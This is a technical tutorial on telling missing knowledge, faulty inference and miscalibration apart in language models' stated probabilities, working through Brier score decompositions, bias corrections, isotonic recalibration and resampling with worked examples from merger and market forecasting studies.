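# How to tell reasoning failures from miscalibration in a model's probability errors

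## What can go wrong between a question and a stated probability

A language model can be asked for the probability of almost any claim, such as that a regulator will block a merger or that the answer it just gave is right. The number it gives is its stated probability. People use these numbers to decide which forecasts to act on and which answers to check, so they need to know whether the numbers are reliable. They also need to know what went wrong when a number is bad, which is harder to work out. Weather forecasters have worked on both problems since at least 1950, and several of the tools come from them.

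In *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) built a system that reads documents about an announced takeover and forecasts how the deal will end. For one deal that ultimately failed, the system gave a probability of 0.95 that the merger would close or a higher bid would arrive.

The system may have lacked a fact that should have lowered the number. It may have had every fact it needed and drawn the wrong conclusion. Or it may have correctly rated this deal as shakier than most but attached the wrong number, 0.95, to that rating. Jajal and colleagues attribute this error to a missing fact. The prompt left out the merger agreement's cap on appraisal payouts, and a breach of that cap would end the merger automatically.

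### From facts to a number

An error can occur at each step between a question and a stated probability. The model starts with facts from its training or the prompt. It draws inferences from them, arrives at an internal judgement of how likely the event is, and then writes a number.

The gap between a forecaster's judgement and the stated probability is an old concern. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished consistency, where the forecast matches the forecaster's own judgement, from quality, where it matches what then happens. Brooks and Doswell (1996) adopted the scheme but set consistency aside because "we have no access to forecasters' judgments". Researchers have some access with language models, since they can read the activations inside the network. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) cites a classifier trained on a model's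 internal states that scored 0.85 at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones, while the model's own assessment scored 0.74. This result covers one model on one set of questions, but it shows that a model's stated probability can leave out information present in its internal states.

The term "internal judgement" is partly a convenience, because nobody has shown that a model arrives at a single probability before it writes one. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats the probability a model assigns to a continuation and the number it states on request as separate measurements, either of which may differ from the correct probability.

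### The three faults

Missing knowledge means that the model lacked a fact that would have changed the correct probability. The payout cap is one example. The same system gave another deal a probability of 0.81 without the information that one shareholder held a blocking stake of more than 30%, and that deal failed too. Missing knowledge can also make a probability too low. The system gave 0.07 to a merger that went through, because the prompt described the deal as an unsigned rumour when the companies had formally announced it that day. The definition covers only facts that would have changed the probability, because any forecaster lacks thousands of facts about a deal and most of them make no difference.

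Faulty inference means the model had the facts but combined them wrongly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) isolates this by asking a question with two candidate answers and separately checking whether the model has the two relevant facts. At high reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had both facts and still chose wrongly in 66 of 2,523 cases (2.6%). At low effort, it did so in 424 of 2,233 cases (19%), about seven times the rate at high effort.

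In a mapping fault, the model's judgement separates likely from unlikely cases, but its stated probabilities are wrong. Suppose a model assigns 0.99 to a group of deals that close 90% of the time, and 0.80 to a group that close half the time. It correctly ranks the first group as more likely to close, but both numbers are too high. Anyone with the track record could correct them with a lookup table.

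Real examples are harder to classify. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that models state higher confidence in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it appears to come from the user. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when they appeared to be the user's and as high as 60% when they appeared to be the model's. Authorship provides no information about the question, so a missing fact can't explain the gap. But the study also finds little difference in confidence between right and wrong answers overall, and a fault only in mapping internal confidence to a stated probability would leave that difference intact.

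Findings differ on how common each fault is. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) calls miscalibration in stated confidence "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit", which would make nearly all of it a mapping fault. Jajal and colleagues found a different pattern in their merger forecasts when they had GPT-5 assign a primary cause to each of their system's 100 worst errors. GPT-5 attributed 60 to missing, stale or incorrect context, 20 to underweighting a fact that was in the prompt, and 17 to identifying the right risks but giving them the wrong probability. It attributed the other 3 to shocks that nobody could have anticipated.

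Neither result generalises well, because a different system would produce a different mix of errors. The merger system had no web search, because search might have leaked the outcomes, so it was bound to miss facts. Training had also already cut its calibration error by more than half.

### One failed forecast proves little

Even if the system had known everything about the first deal and 0.95 had been exactly right, the deal would still have had a 5% chance of failing. When an unlikely event happens, the probability stated for it may still have been correct.

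This also weakens the list of 100 worst errors. The system made 1,115 forecasts on the test deals, and even a flawless forecaster would have had some confident ones fail. Sorting by size of error puts those at the top, and a grader who knows how each deal ended can usually find a reason why it had to end that way. The counts are therefore useful for deciding where to look, but they are a poor measure of how often each fault occurs.

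A single case can sometimes be informative. If a model states a probability of 0.4 for two heads in two tosses of a fair coin, it is wrong before anyone tosses the coin, because the correct probability is 0.25. A single case is also informative if the stated probability moves sharply when someone supplies a relevant fact. Most other tests need many answers.

### The event, or the model's own answer

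Researchers ask models for two different probabilities, and papers often call both "confidence". One is the probability of an event, such as a merger closing. The other is the probability that the model's own answer is right. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves "confidence" for an estimate that a specific answer is correct, and here too "stated confidence" always refers to the model's own answer.

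In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to forecast the same 104 World Cup matches. Each model gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, plus an overall confidence rating between 0 and 1. The averaged event probabilities roughly matched how often the outcomes occurred. The outcome that the model favoured came true 49.8% of the time in the group of forecasts with the lowest relative confidence, and 73.1% of the time in the group with the highest. The confidence rating therefore ranked forecasts usefully, but Schröder and colleagues do not interpret a rating of 0.8 as an 80% chance of being right.

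The meaning of a stated probability also depends on when the model is asked for it. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asks a model how likely it is to solve a question before it attempts an answer, and afterward asks how likely that answer is to be correct. The first probability is about the model's ability to solve the question, and the second is about the specific answer it gave.

Most tests apply to both event probabilities and stated confidence, since each pairs a number with an outcome of 0 or 1. For either, evaluators can split the scores, recalibrate the numbers, supply missing facts or read the written reasoning. Repeated answers are more useful for testing stated confidence. A model can answer the same question fifty times, and the share of right answers is a fair estimate of what its confidence should have been, whereas a merger closes or fails only once. *Position* (2026), which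 argues for training models to be self-consistent, scores stated confidence against this share. To know an event's correct probability, an evaluator has to use problems with calculable odds, such as dice. Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, mostly suit stated confidence because they learn to predict whether the answer is right.

### Scoring the numbers

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

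Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability for case i, yᵢ is the outcome and N is the number of cases. Lower is better. Take the failed merger at 0.95 and add two invented deals that closed, one forecast at 0.90 and one at 0.70:

- 0.95, failed: (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025
- 0.90, closed: (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01
- 0.70, closed: (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09

The mean Brier score is 0.334, which is worse than the 0.25 that answering 0.5 every time would have earned. A single case accounts for 90% of the total error.

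Squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes 0.7 and states q has an expected score of 0.21 + (q − 0.7)², which is lowest at q = 0.7. If the score were the absolute difference instead, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

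Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across a set of answers, and it can be easy to achieve. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, a model that assigns every answer a probability of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

The base rate is the share of cases in which the event happens. About 84% of the mergers closed as announced. A forecaster who looks that up and says 0.84 every time, without reading anything else, would be calibrated on those deals, with a Brier score of 0.134 for whether the deal closes. That score looks respectable, but the forecasts contain no information about any particular deal. Jajal and colleagues therefore also weight their scores so that the rare failures count as much as the completions.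 When a model states its confidence in its own answers, the base rate is its accuracy. Two models answering the same questions are then scored on different outcomes, so comparing their Brier scores partly compares how often they were right.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, halving all of them leaves it unchanged but alters the calibration. Kale reports both AUROC and expected calibration error (the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, across bins) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 before it solves anything. The model separated cases better on logic puzzles than on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.77 versus 0.66, but its calibration error was larger on the puzzles,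 at 0.34 versus 0.07.

### One cause, several effects

In theory, there is some hope of measuring each fault with its own score. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) shows that a prediction is calibrated exactly when it is the correct expectation given some set of information, which can be as small as the base rate. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that for forecasters who use their information perfectly, more information improves the expected proper score, unless the extra facts leave the forecast unchanged. So a perfect reasoner who lacks facts stays calibrated, and the missing facts worsen a different part of the score. Poor calibration would then suggest a fault other than missing knowledge.

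Actual models break this rule because they often fail to allow for the facts they lack, which they must do to stay calibrated. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tests models on questions that depend on a locally defined term, without giving them the definition. The stated confidence of DeepSeek V4 Flash separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.62. Where the term was a common word with a new meaning, the AUROC fell to 0.46, slightly worse than chance. The study also tests Jev, a model designed for probabilistic decisions. Its confidence did little better without the definition but flagged errors well with it. An evaluator who saw only the results without the definition would try to fix the confidence, although the problem was the missing definition.

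Kale finds that calibration and sorting fail together. Translating trivia questions into Marathi raised the calibration error of the probabilities GPT-5.4 stated before solving by only 0.01. On questions about local events in Marathi news, the error was 0.42, compared with 0.20 on the English trivia, and AUROC, which measures sorting, fell from 0.57 to 0.52. Kale acknowledges that the local questions differ from the trivia in other ways too, but missing knowledge is the most likely cause of both changes.

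When a model lacks a relevant fact, it also matters whether it remembers nothing or remembers something false. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, note that a cautious model with little information and a confident one with false memories can earn similar Brier scores. They compared what four models remembered about past prediction-market questions with the models' forecasts on similar new ones. False memories predicted worse forecasts about three times as strongly as absent memories did. The study was observational, so thin training data on a topic might cause both the false memories and the bad forecasts.

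Reading the errors one by one does not reliably show what caused them either. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) had a model sort wrong answers by type of failure and found that categories overlapped on 50.1% of them. In one round, two translated problems had lost a clause that the solution depended on. The models solved the problems as written, but the grader recorded reasoning failures.

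How an overseer should fix a model's probability errors depends on the fault that caused them. Consider a reviewer who checks only the answers on which the model states low confidence. If a mapping fault inflates every stated probability but keeps their order, moving the cut-off solves the problem. If the model lacks a fact and gives no sign of it, it states high confidence in its wrong answers, and the reviewer never sees them. A cut-off strict enough to catch them would send nearly everything to review, so someone has to supply the fact instead. If the model had the information it needed but reasoned badly from it, more documents will not help much, and the money is better spent on more reasoning or a second solver.

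## Splitting the Brier score into reliability, resolution and outcome variance

Two models can earn the same Brier score while making different mistakes. For example, two models might each forecast the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, half of which resolve yes. Model A assigns 95% to 500 questions, of which 375 resolve yes, and 5% to the other 500, of which 125 resolve yes. Model B assigns 65% to 500 questions, of which 325 resolve yes, and 35% to the other 500, of which 175 resolve yes.

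Both models have a Brier score of 0.2275. In Model A's 95% group, each of the 375 questions that came true adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, and each of the 125 that did not adds (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025, for an average of 0.2275. In Model B's 65% group, 325 questions add 0.1225 each and 175 add 0.4225 each, which also averages 0.2275. The lower groups mirror the upper ones, so their averages are the same. Both models did slightly better than answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25.

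An overseer would want to treat the two models differently. Model A sorts the questions better, since 75% of its upper group came true compared with 65% of Model B's, but its probabilities are far too extreme. Model B's probabilities exactly match how often the events happened. In 1973 Murphy published an identity that measures both differences.

### Deriving the identity

The split groups the questions by stated probability. For group k, pₖ is the stated probability, fₖ is the share of the group that came true, and wₖ is the group's share of all the questions. The base rate is b. Model A has two groups of equal weight, with p = 0.95 and f = 0.75 in one, and p = 0.05 and f = 0.25 in the other.

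Within one group, the forecaster pays (1 − p)² on the share f that came true and p² on the rest. The average is:

f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = p² − 2pf + f = (p − f)² + f(1 − f)

The last step adds and subtracts f². The term (p − f)² is the penalty for stating p when f was the right number. The term f(1 − f) is the variance of the outcomes inside the group, which would remain even if the model had stated f. In Model A's 95% group, the penalty is 0.04 and the variance is 0.1875.

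Averaging over all the groups gives:

Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² + Σ wₖfₖ(1 − fₖ)

*External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) recounts that the meteorologist Frederick Sanders had reached this point by 1963. Sanders called the second sum "resolution", and a lower value is better. Murphy later gave the same name to a different quantity, which forecasters want to be high, so "resolution" in an older paper may mean either one.

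Murphy's version splits the second sum again. The base rate is the weighted average of the group frequencies, so Σ wₖ(fₖ − b)² = Σ wₖfₖ² − b². Rearranging gives:

Σ wₖfₖ(1 − fₖ) = b − Σ wₖfₖ² = b(1 − b) − Σ wₖ(fₖ − b)²

This is the law of total variance: the variance of all the outcomes equals the average variance inside the groups plus the variance between them. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) uses the same law to derive the whole identity in a few lines. Putting the pieces together:

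Brier score = reliability − resolution + outcome variance

- Reliability = Σ wₖ(pₖ − fₖ)²
- Resolution = Σ wₖ(fₖ − b)²
- Outcome variance = b(1 − b)

For the two models:

- Model A: 0.04 − 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.2275
- Model B: 0 − 0.0225 + 0.25 = 0.2275

Model A has almost three times Model B's resolution, and its bad numbers cancel the advantage exactly.

### Reading the three terms

The terms are also differences between ordinary Brier scores, as Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, proves. This gives an evaluator a simple procedure, which is to score the same questions three times. For Model A:

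- with the probabilities it stated: 0.2275
- with each probability replaced by its group's observed frequency, so 75% and 25%: 0.1875
- with the base rate, 50%, on every question: 0.25

Reliability is the first score minus the second, or 0.04, which is how much lower Model A's score would have been if it had stated the right probability for each group. Resolution is the third score minus the second, or 0.0625, which is how much lower the corrected probabilities score than the base rate. The correction uses the answers to these questions, so the calculation does not show whether the same correction would work on new ones.

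Outcome variance, the third term, depends only on the questions. Yates gives an example with two diagnosticians. One scores 0.13 on patients of whom 10% have a disease, and the other scores 0.23 on patients of whom 45% have it. Someone who always stated the base rate would score exactly the outcome variance, which is 0.09 for the first group and 0.2475 for the second. The first diagnostician did 0.04 worse than that and the second did 0.0175 better, even though the first has the lower Brier score.

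For stated confidence, the base rate is the model's accuracy, and the gap in outcome variance can be nearly as large. The variance is 0.09 for a model that answers 90% of questions correctly and 0.24 for one that answers 60% correctly.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calls the outcome variance "the score to beat". A forecaster beats it only when its resolution is larger than its reliability term. Models A and B both beat it by 0.0225.

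A model can have high resolution without distinguishing between questions on the same topic, because Murphy's formula compares each group with the overall base rate. Suppose half the questions concern a topic where 80% resolve yes, and the other half concern a topic where 20% do. A model that assigns 80% or 20% according to the topic has a resolution of 0.09, which is higher than Model A's.

Siegert therefore recommends a stronger fallback than the overall base rate where one is available. Siegert's example uses a different score to evaluate forecasts of European summer temperatures. Changing the fallback from the long-run record to one based on the previous summer cut resolution from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees and left reliability unchanged. For a language model, each topic's base rate is a natural choice. In the two-topic example, it would reduce resolution to zero.

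### The Yates and Bröcker forms

Yates splits the score without grouping the forecasts at all:

Brier score = outcome variance + variance of forecasts + (mean forecast − base rate)² − 2 × covariance of forecasts and outcomes

For Model A this is 0.25 + 0.2025 + 0 − 0.225, and for Model B it is 0.25 + 0.0225 + 0 − 0.045. The third term, the squared difference, shows whether a model's probabilities are too high or too low overall, which Murphy's terms do not show separately. It is zero here because both models state 50% on average. Yates also shows that Murphy's reliability term equals the resolution term plus the last three terms of this formula. Because of this algebraic link, a change in how a model sorts questions can alter both reliability and resolution.

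Murphy's identity holds only for the Brier score, but Bröcker (2009), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves a version for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. This version replaces the squared distances with the extra penalty, under the chosen rule, for stating one probability when another is correct. For example, the logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Under this rule, Model A scores 0.225 − 0.131 + 0.693 = 0.787 and Model B scores 0 − 0.046 + 0.693 = 0.647. Lower is again better, so the models no longer tie, and Model A now does worse than someone who always answers 50%. The logarithmic score penalizes confident misses more heavily than the Brier score does. Bröcker warns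 that theory alone cannot determine how a score will rank miscalibrated forecasters. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) extends the decomposition to a wider family of scores and uses the newer names "miscalibration" for reliability and "discrimination" for resolution.

### Model C and the limit of any score

Model C gives the same probability as Model B on every one of the 1,000 questions. Model B received only part of each question's case file and gave the best probability that part supported. Model C received the whole file, which would have justified much sharper forecasts, but used it badly. Perhaps it based each probability only on one weak clue and how often that clue had been right in the past. Its forecasts would then be perfectly calibrated but reflect little of the information in the file.

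Model B has missing knowledge and Model C has faulty inference, but their splits are identical, with a reliability of 0 and a resolution of 0.0225. Their AUROC is also the same, at 0.65, as is every other statistic calculated from stated probabilities and outcomes, because those inputs are the same for both models. Adding more questions or using a better formula would therefore not distinguish the two models.

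Bröcker proves that a better-informed forecaster has at least as much resolution as a worse-informed one, but the proof concerns only information that reaches the forecasts. It applies when someone could imitate the worse-informed forecaster's probabilities by adding random noise to the better-informed forecaster's. The model with the fuller file therefore need not show more resolution, because information that Model C read and then ignored is not in its forecasts.

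Human forecasts are ambiguous in the same way. Yates asked 38 volunteers to forecast 20 college basketball games and to rate how much they knew about the teams. The less they felt they knew, the closer their forecasts were to 50%. Their ratings had almost no relation to the accuracy of their forecasts, with an average correlation of −0.007. As Yates points out, a forecast near 50% may come from someone who has weighed plenty of conflicting evidence or from someone who has hardly any evidence.

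Comparisons of AI systems often run into this problem. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) builds on a proof by Ao and colleagues about systems that combine several model calls. If two such systems differ in both the information they can reach and how they organise the work, nobody can attribute the gap in their results to the organisation. Telling Model B from Model C requires changing what the models see, for example by giving Model B the rest of the file.

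### Why the terms give only a first guess

Poor reliability can come from bad reasoning as well as from a mapping fault, so reliability and resolution don't cleanly separate the two. Model A's judgement is decent and its numbers are too extreme, which suggests a mapping fault, but it could have reached those numbers through bad inference.

Suppose a question starts at even odds, and one clue makes yes three times as likely as no. The correct probability is 75%. The model reads three articles that all repeat this clue and treats them as independent evidence, so it multiplies the odds by three for each article, reaches 27 to 1, and states 96%. The error is in the model's inference, since the stated probability accurately reports what it concluded. But if the model does this on every question, the error will appear in the reliability term. Neglecting base rates can have the same effect.

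A model can read the evidence backwards without losing any resolution. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that resolution ignores direction, so a forecaster who gives 0% to everything that happens and 100% to everything that doesn't has the highest possible resolution. The error appears only in the reliability term, which is then 1.

Takeovers offer a less extreme example. When a company's share price is just below the takeover offer, investors usually expect the deal to close. A model that treats the small gap as a warning might state 35% for deals that close 65% of the time, and 65% for deals that close 35% of the time. Its resolution is 0.0225, the same as Model B's, and its reliability is 0.09. Swapping the two forecasts would bring reliability to 0, but the model's reasoning about the gap would still be wrong.

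A fault in the last step, when the model writes its probability, can also be mistaken for a reasoning failure, because it can lower resolution. For example, a model's internal judgement might sort questions into four equal groups, which come true 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of the time. When it writes its answer, it states 75% for both of the upper groups and 25% for both of the lower ones. Each stated probability matches the observed frequency, so reliability is 0. Resolution is 0.0625, but the internal judgement would have supported 0.085. The model lost this information when it wrote the number, but the split makes it look unable to sort the questions any better.

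Missing knowledge can also worsen both the reliability and resolution terms if the model doesn't allow for the facts it lacks.

The guess is still useful for deciding what to try first. When the reliability and resolution terms are both high, as with Model A, recalibrating the probabilities takes little work and could improve the score a lot. When both are low, recalibration can't help much, so the evaluator should examine the model's inputs and how it used them.

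### Published splits for AI forecasters

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov run Foresight Arena, a public benchmark for AI agents that forecast questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. In May 2026 Nechepurenko and Shuvalov published a split for five agents, all built from Claude Opus 4.6. The agents forecast the same 100 questions, which had resolved after the model's training data ended. The questions covered six subjects, from cryptocurrency to entertainment, and 53% resolved yes, so outcome variance was 0.249 for every agent. The agents could look up a question's details and its past market prices, but could not search the web. They differed only in how they divided the work:

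| Agent | How it reached a forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Research, analysis and forecasting in sequence | 0.013 | 0.109 | 0.153 |
| Ensemble | Three separate forecasts, combined at the end | 0.020 | 0.110 | 0.159 |
| Orchestrator | A planner combined the answers of specialists | 0.025 | 0.112 | 0.162 |
| Debate | Agents read each other's forecasts and revised | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.170 |
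| Consensus | Agents revised until they roughly agreed | 0.026 | 0.094 | 0.181 |

The orchestrator and the pipeline differ in the same way as Models A and B, but on a smaller scale. The orchestrator had slightly higher resolution, but its reliability term was nearly twice the pipeline's, and the pipeline scored better overall. The consensus agent did worst on both terms.

The design removes part of the ambiguity between Models B and C. Every agent used the same model and had access to the same facts, so a difference in resolution is more likely to reflect how an agent used those facts, though it could also be chance. Paired t-tests found no significant difference between any two agents' Brier scores, and the estimates of reliability and resolution are even less certain because they come from only 100 questions split into ten groups.

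Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had also recorded a prediction that the orchestrator would be well calibrated because the planner makes a final adjustment, but the orchestrator's reliability term was the second worst. They suggest that the planner's uncertainty about the specialists' answers made calibration worse, but the split can't confirm that explanation.

The market price did as well as any of the agents, with a Brier score of 0.152. Since the agents could see past prices, much of their resolution may have come from the people betting.

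A second table from the same researchers needs more caution because its numbers are simulated and don't measure any real model. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) lists reliability and resolution for agents with names such as "gpt-5-2" and "claude-opus-4-5", but the names are placeholders. The simulation ran 50 rounds of seven questions each, which gives about 350 forecasts per agent.

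The simulation is also useful because the cause of each agent's errors is known. Three agents estimate the true probability with some error, and two copy the market price and add noise. The three estimators have resolutions of 0.0653, 0.0635 and 0.0587, with reliability terms of 0.0107, 0.0123 and 0.0051. The split identifies only one of the copiers, which has a resolution of 0.0477 and a reliability term of 0.0063. The other has a resolution of 0.0585 and a reliability term of 0.0086, which makes it hard to distinguish from the weakest estimator. The paper describes both copiers as having substantially lower resolution than the market price, but the price's resolution is 0.0581, so this is true only of the first.

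Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, used a much larger set of real forecasts. They gave models 3,000 Polymarket questions with no other material and reported Claude Opus's results by when the questions resolved. Its Brier score was 0.207 on about 1,500 questions that resolved by the end of 2024, which its training data could cover, and 0.193 on about 1,500 that resolved after June 2025. Opus seems to have forecast the newer events better than the older ones.

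The Brier score improved by 0.014, but outcome variance alone fell by 0.018, from 0.233 for the older questions to 0.215 for the newer ones. Resolution fell from 0.048 to 0.034, as one would expect if Opus remembered some of the older events. Reliability improved from 0.023 to 0.012. Li and colleagues also found that the errors of four Claude models became more alike on the newer questions, and they suggest that the models were all hedging towards the base rate. Such hedging would explain the better calibration. But the two periods contain different questions, so some of the change may come from differences in difficulty.

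The Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus outcome variance, so readers can check a published split. Bhaskara and colleagues give one for the probabilities that four models assigned to past events. For Claude Opus 4.7, they list reliability as 0.0102, resolution as 0.0031 and outcome variance as 0.2110. Those terms imply a Brier score of 0.218, but the table gives 0.102. The gaps for the other three models are between 0.09 and 0.14. Grouping slightly different forecasts together often causes a small mismatch, but these gaps are as large as the scores themselves. If the other figures for Opus are right, its resolution should be about 0.12, almost forty times the published value. The published value suggests that Opus could barely distinguish events that happened from events that didn't, but its Brier score was less than half what it would have been if Opus had always forecast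 the base rate.

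## Estimating the parts from a limited number of answers

Models A and B each used only two probabilities, 500 times apiece, so their observed frequencies were easy to count. Real models usually give fewer answers spread over more probabilities. The estimated terms then depend partly on chance and partly on how the evaluator groups the answers.

Here are eight invented forecasts, sorted from lowest to highest:

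| Stated probability | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happened | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

The forecasts have a Brier score of 0.225. Splitting them at 50% gives a lower group that averages 25% and an upper group that averages 75%. The events in each group happened at exactly those rates, so the reliability term is 0. With four groups of equal width, the term is 0.1225. With ten groups, a common choice, each forecast is alone in its group and the term is 0.225. Reliability then equals the whole Brier score, and resolution equals the outcome variance. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* shows that this happens whenever the forecasts all differ and are not grouped.

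The terms may also fail to add up to the Brier score, because Murphy's identity describes the grouped forecasts and ignores differences inside a group. With two groups, the terms give 0 − 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.1875. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a mismatch of 0.003 to 0.006 for models' stated confidence with ten groups.

More data helps, but more slowly than one might hope. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plotted 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different calibration plots from nine, ten and eleven groups. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) studied 8,968 forecasts from each system, and halving the width of the groups still raised both reliability and resolution by about 0.02.

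An evaluator should therefore choose the method before seeing the results. The questions should have played no part in choosing the prompt, training the model or fitting a correction. If the model gives only a few distinct probabilities, each on dozens of questions, grouping by the exact probability works well. Otherwise the evaluator needs fixed groups with a correction for chance, or a method that finds the groups itself. After computing the terms, the evaluator resamples the questions to get an interval for each term.

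### Chance looks like miscalibration

A perfectly calibrated forecaster still gets a positive reliability term. If the forecaster states p on n questions, the share that comes true will differ from p by luck, and the squared gap averages p(1 − p)/n. The group's weight is n/N, so it adds p(1 − p)/N to the term however large it is. For K groups the total is about:

K × p(1 − p)/N

With ten groups, 200 questions and probabilities near 50%, that is 0.0125, almost a third of the reliability term for Model A, whose probabilities were badly exaggerated.

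Chance also makes the groups' observed frequencies differ, which looks like sorting. If every group had a true frequency of 50%, the estimated resolution would still average about 0.011. In *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, Ferro and Fricker (2012) show that the standard method overestimates reliability, underestimates outcome variance, and can either overestimate or underestimate resolution. It slightly underestimates resolution for a forecaster whose predictions in each group always or never come true, since those groups contain no noise to inflate the estimate.

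Their correction estimates the noise in each group and subtracts it:

Corrected reliability = Σ wₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ wₖfₖ(1 − fₖ)/(nₖ − 1)

Here nₖ is the number of questions in group k. The same amount is also subtracted from resolution. Then b(1 − b)/(N − 1) is added to both resolution and outcome variance, which keeps the total unchanged. The formula cannot be used for a group with one question, and it can make the reliability term negative. Ferro and Fricker prove that no unbiased split exists, so some bias will remain.

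The correction matters for the five Foresight Arena agents, whose reliability terms ranged from 0.013 to 0.026. A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose 100 forecasts filled all ten groups would have an average reliability term of about 0.017, so most of the agents' apparent miscalibration could be noise, and ranking them by this term means little. Chance accounts for much less of their resolution, adding about 0.014 to terms that ranged from 0.094 to 0.112.

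### Letting the data choose the groups

Dimitriadis and colleagues propose a method called CORP, which requires no choice of groups. It assumes that events with higher stated probabilities happen at least as often as events with lower ones, and it finds the best-fitting frequencies under that constraint. This is isotonic regression. For the eight forecasts:

1. Write the outcomes in order of stated probability, with 1 for yes: 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1.
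2. Look for a value that is higher than the next one. The 1 at 20% is followed by a 0 at 30%, so merge them and give both the average, 1/2.
3. Check again. That 1/2 is still higher than the 0 at 40%, so merge all three, which gives 1/3.
4. Continue upward. The forecasts at 60%, 70% and 80% merge in the same way and get 2/3.

The fitted frequencies are 0, then 1/3 three times, 2/3 three times, and 1. Their Brier score is 0.167, compared with 0.225 for the original forecasts and 0.25 for the base rate. The reliability term is therefore 0.225 − 0.167 = 0.058, and the resolution is 0.25 − 0.167 = 0.083. Reliability minus resolution plus the base rate's score equals the original forecasts' score exactly. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, CORP estimated the true frequencies more accurately than every grouping scheme they tried, at every sample size.

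CORP also handles backward forecasts differently from Murphy's formula. The takeover model that read the price gap backwards, stating 35% where 65% was right and 65% where 35% was right, had a resolution of 0.0225 under Murphy's formula. CORP cannot fit a falling curve, so it merges all the forecasts at 50%, which gives a resolution of 0 and a reliability term of 0.0675. This result is probably more useful, since a model should not get credit for sorting deals the wrong way round.

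Chance still inflates CORP's reliability term on average. CORP picks the curve that scores best on the same answers used to evaluate it, so the curve scores at least as well on them as the true frequencies would. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) suggests using independent data or cross-validation, in which the evaluator fits the curve on most of the questions, scores it on the rest, and repeats this with different questions held out. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove in *V-ECE* that the cross-validated estimate is too low on average, because a curve fitted on limited data cannot score better than the true one on new questions. Computing the reliability term both ways gives a rough range for its true value.

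Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, fit a straight line instead, which overfits less but can miss a curved pattern of errors. The straight line also lets them test whether two forecasters differ on one term. They compared professional and consumer forecasts of US inflation, whose overall scores often do not differ significantly. The two groups were similarly calibrated, but the professionals had significantly better resolution, as expected of people with more information.

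### Resampling whole questions

To get a confidence interval for each term, the evaluator resamples the questions with replacement, keeping the original number of questions, and recomputes every term. The usual interval is the middle 95% of a term's values after a couple of thousand repetitions.

Resampling has to keep all the answers to one question together. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge 768 biological hypotheses, each with 17 different amounts of evidence, which produced 13,056 forecasts per model. Forecasts about the same hypothesis are far from independent, so the researchers resample whole hypotheses. Questions about the same election or company also need to be resampled together.

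When comparing two models, the evaluator should compute the difference between them within each resample. Li and colleagues do this for Brier scores, using only the markets that both models forecast, so that hard questions count against both. They don't fill in missing forecasts, because forecasts are not missing at random.

Resampling the answers measures the spread of an estimate but doesn't remove its bias. It makes the reliability term more biased, because each resample adds sampling noise to the noise already in the original answers. In the example with 200 questions and ten groups, the calibrated forecaster's reliability term averages 0.0125, but the resampled terms average about 0.024. An interval computed from the resampled terms can lie entirely above the original estimate.

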